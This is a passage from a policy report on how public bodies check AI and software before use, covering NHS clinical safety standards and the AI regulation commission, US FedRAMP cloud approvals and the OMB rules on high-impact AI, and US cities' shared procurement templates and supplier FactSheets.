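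The count could also err in the other direction. The request explicitly covered products with no clinical purpose, such as clerical software. This matches the wording of the standards, but later NHS guidance describes them as covering tools that affect a patient's care in real time or close to it. Some of the 70% may be systems that could hardly hurt anyone. Oskrochi and colleagues describe the unassured tools as ones that influence patient care, which their question does not establish.

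The headline figure of more than 10,000 tools without any assurance is an extrapolation. Organisations that answered every question reported that 5,982 of their 8,536 deployments had no assurance, and the researchers applied roughly that rate to the other 6,000 or so deployments. The study gives no separate figure for AI and excludes general practice and social care, where the same standards apply.

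The presence or absence of a safety document does not prove whether anyone thought about the risks. Oskrochi and colleagues know of safety cases that were barely altered templates, or that organisations had copied from elsewhere without adapting them. Training to become a safety officer typically takes nine to 12 hours, much of it through online modules. The researchers did not assess the quality of any safety case, so 17.3% is the share of tools with the right paperwork, not necessarily the share that someone had examined properly.

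Two of the four, Youssof Oskrochi and Keith Grimes, sell clinical safety services and declared this interest. It is more reason to be cautious about their remedies, which include more training and more safety officers, than about their numbers, which anyone can check against trusts' published replies. Ben Jeeves, who chairs a national council of clinical safety officers, called the findings alarming but not surprising, according to Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*.

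Safety officers disagree about how much the gap matters. Their council argued in 2024 that old systems that have run for years without trouble probably carry less risk. The researchers reply that software faults can stay hidden for a long time. A coding error in one supplier's version of QRISK2, a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of heart disease, went uncorrected from 2009 to 2016 and affected at least 260,000 people.

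The QRISK2 example shows that a system can be faulty without obvious signs of trouble. But the error was in the supplier's software, and a GP practice filling in a hazard log would probably not have found it. Local assessment is better at catching problems of fit, such as a hospital sending orders to the wrong department after a new system goes live. Finding errors like the QRISK2 one requires testing the product itself, and one good test would serve every practice that uses it.

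Like Ohio's requirement that school districts adopt an AI policy, the standards mandate a safeguard, but compliance was far lower than Ohio's is likely to be. A district can adopt the state's model policy in one board meeting, while an NHS trust has to write and update a document for each tool, and no inspector asks to see it. A trust can also formally commit to the standard, as the Birmingham policy shows, but that does not mean it has a safety case for each system.

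*Unfit for the future?*, a later paper by the same group, examines the reasons for low compliance. Its publisher, BMJ Group (2026), quotes the researchers as wanting central assessment combined with local risk management, and a regulator with power to enforce. According to EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS*, they think some risks depend on how each organisation sets up the technology, so central assessment would miss them.

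### Note-taking software arrives before the paperwork

In the NHS, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the record is called ambient voice technology. It spread quickly because it saves typing and a doctor can start using it without a procurement team. In April 2025 NHS England published guidance requiring organisations that adopted it to complete the DCB0160 safety case, assess the risks to patients' data and make sure clinicians checked what the software wrote. NHS England also warned that an organisation could still be liable if the software contributed to harm.

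In June the NHS's national chief clinical information officer told the service in a letter that products which did not meet its standards were already in wide use. Grimes and Oskrochi (2025), in *The NHS's digital blind spot*, say the letter exposed how many clinicians were unaware of their legal obligations. They describe meeting well-intentioned professionals who had deployed tools without understanding the safety requirements. This is an impression from their clinical and commercial work, not a count, but the letter suggests that the problem was not rare.

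This failure differed from the one in the freedom-of-information study. A trust with 49 systems and two safety officers may know the rules and be years behind on the work, while a GP who downloads a note-taking app may never have heard of the rules, and so would not write a hazard log even with time to spare. Guidance helps the GP if it reaches them, but it does little for a trust with a backlog.

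In January 2026 NHS England opened a national register of suppliers of note-taking products. To be listed, a supplier declares that its product meets NHS requirements, including those on clinical safety and data protection. Like the compliance tables of England's education suppliers, these declarations are the suppliers' own attestations, but the NHS collects them in one place.

### Does the register replace local checks?

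DCB0160 still formally applies to every organisation that switches on a listed product, and the supplier's declaration can't describe local conditions, such as a practice's use of interpreters. The register was designed to come before the local check and covers the manufacturer's side. In the freedom-of-information study, organisations had no manufacturer's safety case on file for about three-quarters of deployments. A hospital that buys from the register at least has a public statement that the manufacturer has done its part.

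Whether the register supports local checks depends on how buyers read it. A busy practice manager who sees a product on an NHS list may reasonably take it as approved and make no further checks. Ontario's school boards did something similar when they relied on security certifications mentioned on PowerSchool's website, and nobody told them at the time that this was a mistake. The study of safety cases took place before the register existed, so it can't show whether listed products have more local safety cases than others. Repeating the study's request, limited to note-taking tools, would answer the question with fairly little work.

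The register would support local work better if it included the documents themselves. Oskrochi and colleagues want a central database of manufacturers' safety cases, preferably public, and a way for trusts to share their own assessments and warn one another about incidents. A safety officer could then start from the hazards another hospital had found and add those specific to the local wards. Some would copy the other hospital's document and change only the name, as already happens. But 70% of the deployments in the study had no hazard log, and a copied one that somebody reads is probably better than nothing.

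Local checks have since become more important for many of these products. NHS England's 2025 guidance said that software using generative AI to summarise consultations would probably count as a medical device, and so be regulated by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). But the agency recently clarified that the present rules on medical devices do not cover products meant only to transcribe or summarise conversations, draft letters or propose codes that a clinician then checks, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. It advised users of such products to consider carefully how to deploy them safely. This leaves the two safety standards as the main safeguard specific to clinical risk for summarising tools.

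### The National Commission's 44 recommendations

In September 2025 the MHRA set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, chaired by the hospital consultant Alastair Denniston. In its report of 10 September 2026, the commission argues that regulators designed the present rules for products that stay the same after approval, while AI products change quickly and perform differently from place to place. The government accepted all 44 of its recommendations on 6 October.

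Staged authorisation is the most novel of the proposals. The MHRA would let a promising AI model into use early under close supervision and tight limits, then allow wider use as evidence built up. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. The Commission suggests pairing staged authorisation with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI.

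Limiting early use to providers that can show readiness makes it safer but weakens the evidence, because those providers will tend to be large, well-staffed hospitals. A tool that does well there may do worse elsewhere, as the varying thresholds for Epic's sepsis model in four American health systems suggest. The regulator would also need results from some ordinary hospitals before giving a model full permission.

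Monitoring throughout a product's life is meant to catch such differences. Manufacturers already have to watch for problems with medical devices on the market, but the Commission also wants regular performance reports on AI devices and a clear process for reporting a decline. It wants the public to be able to look up a particular device's safety information, including incidents. English schools have no equivalent, since the data protection regulator did not name the education companies it audited.

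### Who would do what

The Commission wants regulators, suppliers and healthcare providers to have distinct duties. The regulator would authorise products and collect reports, and could fine manufacturers that break the law. Suppliers would report falling performance and new risks. Contracts would set out the risk controls that supplier and provider had each promised, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities", in the report's words.

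The provider would still have considerable responsibility for judging whether it was ready for a product, applying the risk controls and governing the tool in use. The government's health departments would build a toolbox to help, and providers that shared their own methods would get access to a collection of other providers' methods. This collection would be close to the exchange of safety cases that Oskrochi and colleagues ask for, but it would contain methods rather than assessments.

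Written contracts could settle some arguments about blame. Commissioners agreed that unclear liability was a significant barrier to adoption, according to MHRA's *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes*. But a contract helps only if the hospital can tell when the supplier has broken it, and most of the Ontario boards had no regular way of checking.

Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which carried out research for the Commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to implement and monitor AI safely at the scale now needed. The freedom-of-information study gives fair reason to doubt that it does. Trusts that have not written a safety case for most of their existing software would have to take on continuous monitoring as well. The recommendations could reduce this burden if suppliers did most of the measuring and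 hospitals only had to provide data and act on warnings, but how to divide the work has not yet been settled.

Most of the plan is not yet in force. The table shows the position on 6 October 2026, the day the government responded. The government's timetable comes from the MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), and the information on the review of the two standards comes from NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*.

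| Measure | Position |
|---|---|
| Safety cases under DCB0129 and DCB0160 | In force. NHS England is reviewing both standards, and its consultation closed on 11 September 2026 |
| Trials of monitoring methods with real products (the MHRA's "AI Airlock", phase 3) | Under way. Applications opened on 6 October, with the first developers to be chosen in November |
| New approach to changes in AI devices after approval | Not in force. The MHRA promised draft guidance by December 2026 |
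| Clearer rules on which AI tools count as medical devices, and in which risk class | Not in force. Consultation to begin in 2027 |
| Staged authorisation | Not in force. The government is "exploring" it |
| Fines, public safety information, contract terms and readiness toolbox | Accepted but not in force. A full timetable is due by spring 2027 |

Accepting a recommendation to explore something does not commit the government to much, so the timetable due in spring will be more informative than the count of 44 recommendations. The rules on what counts as a medical device may matter most for the tools doctors already use. Many AI products are in Class I, the lowest-risk class, where the manufacturer can usually declare its own compliance, and the Commission thinks some of them may need more oversight. But the MHRA's new powers would cover only medical devices, so a note-taking tool outside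 that definition would not be subject to staged authorisation or performance reporting, however many GPs used it.

That makes the NHS England review the more urgent of the two reforms for such tools. Oskrochi and colleagues argue that new standards will have little effect unless someone outside the organisation checks compliance. They are probably right, given that the present standards have been law since 2012. A yearly return listing each AI tool and the date of its last local safety assessment would be a modest start. NHS England could see which trusts had fallen behind, and trusts that couldn't complete the return would learn that they didn't know what software they were running.

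## United States federal agencies: reusable cloud approvals and required AI safeguards

In England's health service, every trust has to write its own safety case, even for software that hundreds of other trusts already use. US federal agencies once took a similar approach to buying cloud services, meaning software or computing power that a supplier runs in its own data centres. Each agency checked a service's security for itself, even if another agency had already done so, and agencies sometimes read the same federal rules differently. In 2011 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) so that one check could serve all agencies. FedRAMP now also approves AI services such as ChatGPT. A separate 2025 White House memorandum requires agencies to add safeguards when they use AI for decisions that seriously affect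 people.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes FedRAMP's method as "do once, use many times" in *Cloud Security* (2024). Agencies must use FedRAMP for nearly all cloud services. The main exception is a private cloud that one organisation runs entirely inside federal buildings.

### From first check to reuse

Most services have reached approval through an agency that wanted to use them. The process has six steps:

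1. The supplier rates how much harm a breach could do (low, moderate or high) and writes a plan explaining how it meets the standard security controls for that level, such as encryption.
2. It hires an outside assessment firm that FedRAMP recognises. The firm tests the controls and reports the results.
3. The supplier writes a schedule for fixing the weaknesses that the firm found.
4. The sponsoring agency reviews all this and, if it accepts the remaining risk, issues an "authority to operate".
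5. FedRAMP's own office, in the General Services Administration, reviews the documents and lists the service as authorised on a public marketplace.
6. Other agencies use the same documents to issue their own authorities to operate, while the assessment firm returns periodically to test the controls again.

The mandate specifies which assessment agencies should rely on, but each agency still has the final say on whether the remaining risk is acceptable for its own work. A second route to approval, through a board of officials from three departments, had closed by late 2024.

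Reuse grew quickly. The 24 largest agencies held 390 FedRAMP authorisations in June 2017, 926 in July 2019 and 1,478 in April 2023. The marketplace listed 300 authorised services in 2023, so the average service had about five authorisations from these agencies, including its sponsor's. Use was uneven, with six agencies holding at least 100 authorisations each and 13 holding fewer than 50.

### Agencies that used unapproved services

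The requirement to use FedRAMP took effect in 2012, but many agencies did not follow it. GAO's *Cloud Computing Security*, an audit published in December 2019, found that 15 of 24 agencies were using services that FedRAMP had not authorised. One agency had 90 of them, and the other 14 had 157 between them. The auditors examined paperwork at four agencies and found that each had left some required information out of plans for fixing security weaknesses. Even so, almost half of the 24 agencies thought the programme had improved the security of their data.

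By the last quarter of 2022, nine agencies told OMB they were using unauthorised services. One was the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP. Fourteen said they used only authorised services, and the Defense Department reported separately because its data are classified.

The agencies' answers may not be reliable, so the apparent progress since 2019 is uncertain. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs were among the 14 that reported no unauthorised services to OMB. Yet both told GAO's auditors that they had used some, either because they had special needs or because the services were older than FedRAMP, though they may have been describing different periods. GAO had asked OMB in 2019 to monitor agencies and hold them to account, but four years later OMB had not fully done so. The auditors also found that OMB had not made sure that agencies' reports were complete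 and accurate, a weakness that the NHS's safety cases share.

### Who pays for the first check

The first agency to approve a service does most of the review, and other agencies can reuse its approval. The auditors asked six agencies what sponsoring a service had cost them between 2020 and 2022. The estimates ranged from $12,000 to $706,000, with most between $69,000 and $400,000. Veterans Affairs estimated an average of about $380,000 per service across 27 services. Eight suppliers reported costs between $300,000 and $3.7 million.

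These figures are rough because respondents counted different things. One supplier's $367,000 covered only the assessment firm's fee, while a small company's $3 million included staff, contractors and rebuilding its systems. OMB had never told agencies what to record, so it could not tell whether FedRAMP was saving money, which was one of the reasons for creating the program.

The costs help explain why suppliers struggled to find sponsors. Four of the 13 suppliers in the audit said agencies wanted to use their services but not to pay for sponsoring them. A trade association quoted by FedRAMP (2025) said several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used and relied on other departments' work. This is the spillover problem that Oates described. As a result, a small software company could meet every security requirement and still have no way to sell to federal agencies.

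### Clearing the backlog

By autumn 2024, FedRAMP's final reviews were taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two. Almost 90 cloud services were waiting, and the office planned to finish only 50 in the following year. In 13 years it had authorised just over 350.

It then authorised 144 services in the year to September 2025, cleared the backlog and cut the final review to under 30 days. Agencies also issued 350 new approvals that reused existing assessments. The office lost more than 50 staff that year and had 28 left in September, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

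Reviewers worked faster partly because their task had changed. According to FedRAMP, the final review stopped trying to eliminate all risk and focused on whether agencies had the information they needed to make their own decisions. Some of the earlier delay was probably wasteful, since reviewers were rereading documents that an assessment firm and an agency had already approved. But if the central office no longer judges whether a service is safe enough, an agency with few security staff has to read the documents and make that judgment itself, which is much of the work that FedRAMP was supposed to spare it.

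The marketplace listed 557 services in early November 2026, according to FedRAMP, 86% more than in April 2023. On 17 July 2026, FedRAMP stopped publishing figures on how often agencies reuse these approvals, according to its site's change log.

### FedRAMP 20x and AI services

In March 2025 the General Services Administration announced a redesign, FedRAMP 20x. Suppliers show that they meet a set of "Key Security Indicators", with evidence that software can largely collect and check, instead of writing long descriptions of their security as they did under the older process. They also put their security reports in an online repository where agencies can see them, and they no longer need an agency sponsor. Dropping the sponsor requirement directly addresses the spillover problem, because no single agency has to pay for a first check that all the others rely on.

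Automated evidence can also be kept up to date. An assessor's report describes a system as it was during the visit, while a program can check every day whether, for example, all staff accounts still require a second proof of identity. However, the program can only check what somebody thought to include.

FedRAMP tested its redesign, called FedRAMP 20x, in two pilots. The second, from November 2025 to March 2026, admitted companies that had passed the first, AI services that FedRAMP had prioritized, and a few other services that agencies urgently needed. It drew 14 qualifying submissions, according to FedRAMP (2026). FedRAMP had published its criteria for prioritizing AI services in August 2025 and added ChatGPT to the priority list two weeks later. New rules in June 2026 made the redesigned process more widely available.

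FedRAMP also changed its vocabulary in May 2026. It now calls an authorisation a certification and grades services in classes from A, a new entry level, to D, which replaces "high". Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, reported in November that the AI search company Perplexity had earned the first full Class C certification, roughly the old "moderate" level. ChatGPT had a pilot certificate in the same class, and Google's Gemini for Government had one in Class B. Nearly 100 other products, including some from Anthropic, had started the process. FedRAMP said that agencies already used the pilot products widely, but admitted that it lacked the data to show this.

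Low prices have also encouraged agencies to adopt AI. In 2025 the administration announced agreements that let them buy ChatGPT for $1, Gemini for 47 cents and Grok for 42 cents. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, compared these offers to a free security upgrade that Microsoft once gave federal customers, who found it costly to leave when the trial ended.

A certificate for an AI service covers its information security, such as who can read an official's prompts and how the supplier protects stored files, but not whether the model summarises a medical file correctly or treats applicants fairly.

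### GovRAMP for states and cities

State and local governments do not have to use FedRAMP. GovRAMP, a non-profit organisation known as StateRAMP until 2025, offers them a voluntary version based on the same federal catalogue of security controls. State agencies, cities, universities and school districts can ask suppliers for a GovRAMP status when they buy. A city that already copies another city's procurement template could add this requirement in one sentence.

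A compulsory scheme in Texas gives suppliers a reason to join a voluntary one, GovRAMP. The state requires cloud suppliers to hold its own certificate, TX-RAMP. Elevate's *GovRAMP vs FedRAMP*, a consultancy's guide for suppliers, explains that a company with GovRAMP's "Ready" status qualifies for TX-RAMP's second level. It advises companies that expect to sell in other states to get GovRAMP first. A supplier may therefore pay for the GovRAMP assessment even if most of its customers never ask for one, and those customers benefit too.

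GovRAMP has one advantage over the school districts' shared privacy contract: an outside firm examines the supplier's security, so the buyer doesn't have to rely only on the supplier's promise. But the cost of the assessment may shut out small suppliers.

### The stolen key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. They reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, according to IT Brew (2024). The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and the hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, CIO Dive reported. FedRAMP had approved the government version of the service for information of "moderate" sensitivity.

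The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated serious cyber incidents, explained in its 2024 report how the attack worked. When someone logs in, Microsoft's systems issue a digital token, signed with a secret key, which the mail service accepts as proof of identity. The hackers had obtained a key from 2016 that Microsoft used for consumer accounts and should have retired years earlier. Because of a separate flaw, the mail service for organisations also accepted tokens signed with this key, so the hackers could forge a token for almost any mailbox. Microsoft never established how they got the key.

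The US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the 2023 Microsoft Exchange intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*). It blamed a series of avoidable errors and what it called an inadequate security culture at Microsoft.

An assessor checking Microsoft's government mail service would have had little reason to look at an old key for consumer accounts. Two of PowerSchool's security checks had similarly left out its support portal. A shared approval also does not limit the damage once a supplier fails. Every agency that had relied on the approval was exposed to the same key, so one failure affected several departments and some foreign organisations at once.

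The State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the 2023 attack on Exchange Online when it noticed suspicious activity on 15 June, according to ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*. Its security staff had written their own alert for unusual access to mailboxes, and this local monitoring ended up protecting the other departments too. The alert depended on detailed logs that Microsoft then sold only with its more expensive licences, so an agency with a cheaper licence could not have used the same method. After the attack, Microsoft agreed to give more customers these logs at no extra charge.

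### An approval that FedRAMP could not refuse

GCC High, a more secure Microsoft package for sensitive government work, spread before the check on it was complete. The main account is *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026), a ProPublica investigation based on internal documents and interviews.

An assessment firm and the Justice Department reviewed Microsoft's GCC High, and the department began using it in early 2020. FedRAMP's reviewers then asked for diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted data as it moved between servers. The reviewers said other large suppliers routinely provided such diagrams. After three years, 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, they still did not have what they needed, and they ended the process in October 2023. Microsoft's representative replied that FedRAMP had no standard for the drawings, so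 there was "always something missing".

A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024. His team could examine only two of the package's many services, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". By then other agencies and defence contractors were using GCC High, partly because they took the Justice Department's approval as a sign that it was safe. The team decided that a refusal would disrupt too many of these users. FedRAMP authorised the package with conditions on 26 December 2024 and warned of unknown risks in a cover report. Microsoft told Dudley and Burke that it had met the conditions and had never received the team's criticisms.

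The pooled assessment failed here because agencies could reuse the first approval before FedRAMP had confirmed it. Each new user made it harder for FedRAMP to reject the service, so one agency's decision, which may have been a mistake, became a national commitment. The same pressure could build around AI services that agencies adopt for a dollar each, since staff will have changed how they work by the time a reviewer finds a serious fault.

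Another weakness is that the supplier chooses and pays the firm that assesses its product. FedRAMP knew that this could soften reports, so it encouraged firms to share their doubts in private. A former reviewer said two firms had privately told FedRAMP that they could not get the information they needed from Microsoft to assess GCC High properly. One of them, Kratos, denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and the other did not answer questions. The General Services Administration says the arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards. But if firms needed a private channel to express their doubts, agencies that read only the formal reports were missing information.

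The Justice Department learned of another gap from ProPublica in 2025. Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain government systems, including GCC High, although the department's rules required US citizens for such work. The written security plan had not mentioned these engineers. Microsoft said it had told department officials about them before 2020, and it has since ended the practice.

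### Required safeguards for "high-impact" AI

FedRAMP approves a cloud service regardless of how an agency uses it. OMB's memorandum M-25-21, issued on 3 April 2025, regulates how agencies use "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. A chatbot that drafts meeting notes would not count, but a system that decides which benefit claims to investigate for fraud probably would.

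For each high-impact use, the memorandum requires seven practices. The agency must test the system before using it, assess its likely effects in writing, and keep monitoring it. It must train the staff who operate the system and make sure a person can step in. It must also give affected people a way to appeal, and seek the views of users and the public. If the agency can't see inside a supplier's model, it can test the model by sending queries and studying the answers. Most of the seven practices involve local validation and oversight, which a FedRAMP certificate can't supply.

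| | FedRAMP | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The security of a cloud service | One agency's use of AI for a particular purpose |
| Who checks | A firm the supplier pays, then the sponsoring agency or FedRAMP | The agency itself |
| Can others reuse the check? | Yes | Only in part, since the risks depend on the use |
| Who can allow exceptions? | Few formal exceptions, but agencies have used unauthorised services | The agency's chief AI officer |

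Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed these practices, and had to stop any high-impact use that did not comply. They can lawfully avoid the requirements in several ways. The memorandum lists uses presumed to be high-impact, but an agency can conclude in writing that a particular system on the list does not meet the definition. Small pilots are exempt under certain conditions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical work. The officer must report each waiver to OMB, and the agency must publish a summary.

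This flexibility makes sense because an agency knows far better than OMB whether a system drives a decision or is one of many things an official reads. The memorandum also blocks the easiest way around the safeguards, because a use can count as high-impact even if a human makes the final decision. But the chief AI officer, who rules on exceptions, is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency, a conflict like the one England's education department faces.

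Agencies have to publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, which should let outsiders see how they classify each use. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office reported that 20 of 23 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five had given complete information on every one. In July 2025 it reported that the uses listed by 11 agencies had nearly doubled in a year, from 571 to 1,110, and that generative AI uses had risen from 32 to 282. Both audits came out before the April 2026 deadline, so they show how well agencies kept their inventories and how fast the inventories grew, but not whether anyone had tested the listed systems.

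An inventory also depends on each agency recognising and declaring its own high-impact uses, and experience with FedRAMP gives some reason to doubt that every agency will. The Treasury and Veterans Affairs told auditors about unauthorised cloud services that did not appear in their answers to OMB, and cloud services are easier to count than uses of AI. An auditor could sample systems that an agency has classed as ordinary, ask the officials who use them what they do with the results, and count how many should have been on the high-impact list.

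## Cities and councils: shared templates, a public register and European duties

The White House memorandum on high-impact AI applies only to federal agencies. American cities and counties mostly decide for themselves how to check the AI they use, and many now work from templates that other cities wrote. In the United Kingdom, councils can publish details of their AI tools on a national register that central departments must use. A European Union law will require public bodies to assess some AI systems before using them, but that duty has not yet taken effect.

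### San José and the GovAI Coalition

In 2023, staff in San José, California, asked technology companies how their products used and protected data, but the companies were reluctant to say. Officials elsewhere had the same problem. According to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition*, about 50 agencies joined a first meeting that November. Like the school districts that share a privacy contract, they hoped to bargain more effectively as a group.

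The GovAI Coalition published its first templates in March 2024, and its *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) explains how they fit together. The AI FactSheet has 23 open questions for the supplier, including what data it trained the system on and how well the system performs. The Vendor Agreement is an addendum that a city can attach to its contract. Its ten provisions cover matters such as bias, human oversight, incidents and audits. It also requires the supplier to complete a FactSheet and keep it up to date. The coalition's *AI Policy Template* (2025) commits an agency to reviewing the risks of an AI system and obtaining a FactSheet or equivalent. These templates deal with the AI itself, while GovRAMP lets cities share checks of a supplier's security.

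A FactSheet is only the supplier's attestation. The Vendor Agreement is stronger because a city can enforce a contract.

The GovAI Coalition grew from about 150 member agencies in March 2024 to more than 850 in August 2025, according to its slides (GovAI Coalition, 2025). Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit* reported that membership had passed 900 by April 2026. Government Technology's publisher hosts the coalition's yearly summit. Joining commits an agency to very little, so the coalition's own targets from 2024 are a better test of whether the templates spread.

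| | Target for March 2025 | Reported in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FactSheets submitted by suppliers | 200 | More than 50 |
| Examples of AI use shared by agencies | 45 | More than 50 |
| Agencies with policies or practices based on the templates | 100 | Some, but no number given |

Agencies shared examples of their AI use about as readily as the coalition had hoped, but suppliers produced perhaps a quarter of the expected FactSheets. The slides also mention shared purchasing contracts, but give the number as more than 100 in one place and more than 50 in another.

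The coalition has depended heavily on San José, where a team of five coordinated the first templates. The city's taxpayers have covered much of the cost of maintaining the shared safeguards for hundreds of other cities. In April 2026 the city council voted unanimously to turn the coalition into an independent non-profit. San José Spotlight reported that the Packard Foundation would give $150,000 towards the move, and that other foundations were interested but reluctant to pay while a government ran the coalition.

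### How AI gets into a city without a tender

The templates depend on a city knowing when it is buying AI, but Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) found in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* that cities often don't know. They interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024.

When a city makes a large purchase, it usually publishes a request for proposals. Suppliers reply in writing, a committee scores them, and lawyers negotiate a contract. Each step gives somebody a chance to ask what the system was trained on or what happens if it is wrong. The interviewees described several ways of buying AI that skip most of these steps:

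- An employee can use a city payment card for anything below a set price, which varies from city to city.
- Some tools are free, or arrive as a donation. Palantir, for example, gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as a gift.
- A city can "piggyback" on a contract that another government has already signed, often without renegotiating the terms.
- A supplier can add AI features to software that the city already uses.

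Price limits exist because checking every purchase would be slow and cheap purchases were usually low-risk. AI has weakened the link between price and risk. One official recalled an employee using a free transcription tool without a proper consent process, which could have exposed residents' information to the supplier. Because the tool was free, no purchasing rule applied. In that official's city, the technology department often learned about small purchases only after other departments had made them, if at all.

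Johnson and colleagues conclude from interviews, not a count of purchases, that cities acquire most AI outside formal tenders. They found the cities through their own contacts, and large cities were over-represented, so the share for American local government as a whole is unknown. But smaller places probably use formal tenders even less, since more of their purchases fall below the value at which a tender is required.

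Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review, in which an employee who wants a tool must first ask specialists in the technology department, whatever the tool's price. On paper, this covers every tool. One city built the review into the central system that already handled all its purchases, so its staff were fairly confident of catching everything. Most of the others had no such system and relied on employees knowing to ask.

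Most of the cities planned to use only the questions and clauses in GovAI's templates that mattered most to them. This is early evidence that members use the material, because the interviews ended three months after the templates came out. Selective use makes sense for a city with its own lawyers, but it weakens the bargaining power that the coalition was meant to create, since suppliers face many different versions of the same request.

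### What suppliers refuse to disclose

Some suppliers were helpful. One was open about the limits of its autonomous drones, and the city changed its rules to keep them out of places where they were less accurate. But Johnson and colleagues heard many more accounts of suppliers refusing to say whether they would train their models on the city's data, whether the training material included copyrighted work, or how accuracy differed between demographic groups. These suppliers often cited intellectual property.

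The outcome depended on who in the city could refuse a purchase. One city's policy required its AI reviewers to approve a product before purchase. When a supplier told the city's data chief that basic performance information was "proprietary", she turned the product down. In other cities the reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead although the supplier had not met the city's standards. Cities with existing contracts were in an even weaker position, and several officials struggled to switch off AI features that had appeared in office software their colleagues used every day.

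A privacy specialist said their department asked suppliers for performance statistics but had no way of knowing whether the numbers were good. Another team bought a chatbot without discussing with the supplier the risk that it would give residents wrong information. One city had to invent its own measures to check whether its gunshot detection system still worked, because the supplier offered neither results nor advice on testing.

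### Inside 39 FactSheets

In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 FactSheets that suppliers had submitted to the coalition by October 2025. Two researchers scored each one from 1 to 3, using criteria published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American non-profit. The team also interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies.

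Suppliers were best at saying what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score on this. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one reported no performance results, though 18 of them mentioned a measure such as accuracy. Some suppliers gave a number, such as 90% accuracy in internal tests, without saying what the tests contained. No supplier reported a result on a publicly available dataset, so a city could not compare two products.

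The coalition mainly checks that FactSheets are complete, so a FactSheet with only vague answers could pass. These researchers volunteered with the coalition and partnered with its leaders, so they probably did not set out to find fault.

The suppliers gave two main explanations. Some build on another company's model and can't find out what it was trained on. Others fear that competitors will read what they write, because the coalition publishes the FactSheets and public-records laws can expose anything sent to an American government. Hundreds of cities can reuse a FactSheet only if they can see it, but suppliers are less willing to disclose information as more people gain access. FedRAMP's redesign partly avoids this problem by letting agencies read security reports without opening them to everyone.

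Kuehnert and colleagues still think FactSheets are useful for starting a conversation. One official said a supplier had answered more freely because it knew the questions weren't a trap. They advise the coalition not to base any certification on FactSheets alone, and they want independent audits, trials and system testing as well.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, proposes that state governments require a fact sheet from any supplier winning or renewing an AI contract. This would almost certainly produce more fact sheets, but it is much less certain to improve the answers, since suppliers could meet the condition with the same vague sentences. A state could prevent this by specifying which test to run and which figure to report, though somebody would have to design a test for each kind of tool.

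### What local policies say, and who has one

The CDT analysed the published AI policies of 21 American cities and counties. According to Route Fifty's *How local governments are keeping AI under control*, the researchers found that local governments had largely borrowed wording from one another and from groups such as GovAI. DiMaggio and Powell would call this copying mimetic. It takes little effort and is often sensible.

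Fourteen of the 21 policies make staff responsible for using AI appropriately. Lebanon, New Hampshire, warns that employees could lose their jobs for breaking the rules, and Baltimore forbids staff to use generative AI for decisions or public communications without checking and refining the results. In this respect the councils' policies are better directed than American school policies, which mostly addressed pupils and neglected staff. But staff can only catch errors they can see. A caseworker can correct a wrong date in an AI summary, but finding out that a scoring tool is less accurate for one group of residents requires information from the supplier, which cities struggle to get.

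The sample includes only places that had published a policy, and most places probably have none. Jordan (2026) reports in *How NLC's AI & Emerging Tech Forum Is Advancing Responsible AI*, a National League of Cities post, that 96% of mayors are interested in using AI but only 9% of local governments have formal policies for using it internally. *Developing and Updating AI Use Policies* (Coates' Canons, September 2026), from the University of North Carolina's School of Government, noted that many local governments still had no policy or guidelines for staff.

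Even these figures may overstate how well small towns are doing. According to Route Fifty's *While Washington talks AI, 16,000 small towns are on their own* (2026), professional associations survey their own members, usually by emailing a city manager, and many small towns don't belong to an association or employ a manager. Fewer than 10% of the 635 responses to a 2024 survey by ICMA, the association of city and county managers, came from places with under 2,500 residents. Almost half of the respondents called AI a low priority.

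The same bias affects GovAI's reach. If 16,000 small towns are about three-quarters of American municipalities, the coalition's 900 agencies would equal roughly 4% of the total, and some of those agencies are counties, states or transit authorities. But the coalition said its members represented 100 million people in March 2024, when it had only about 150 of them.

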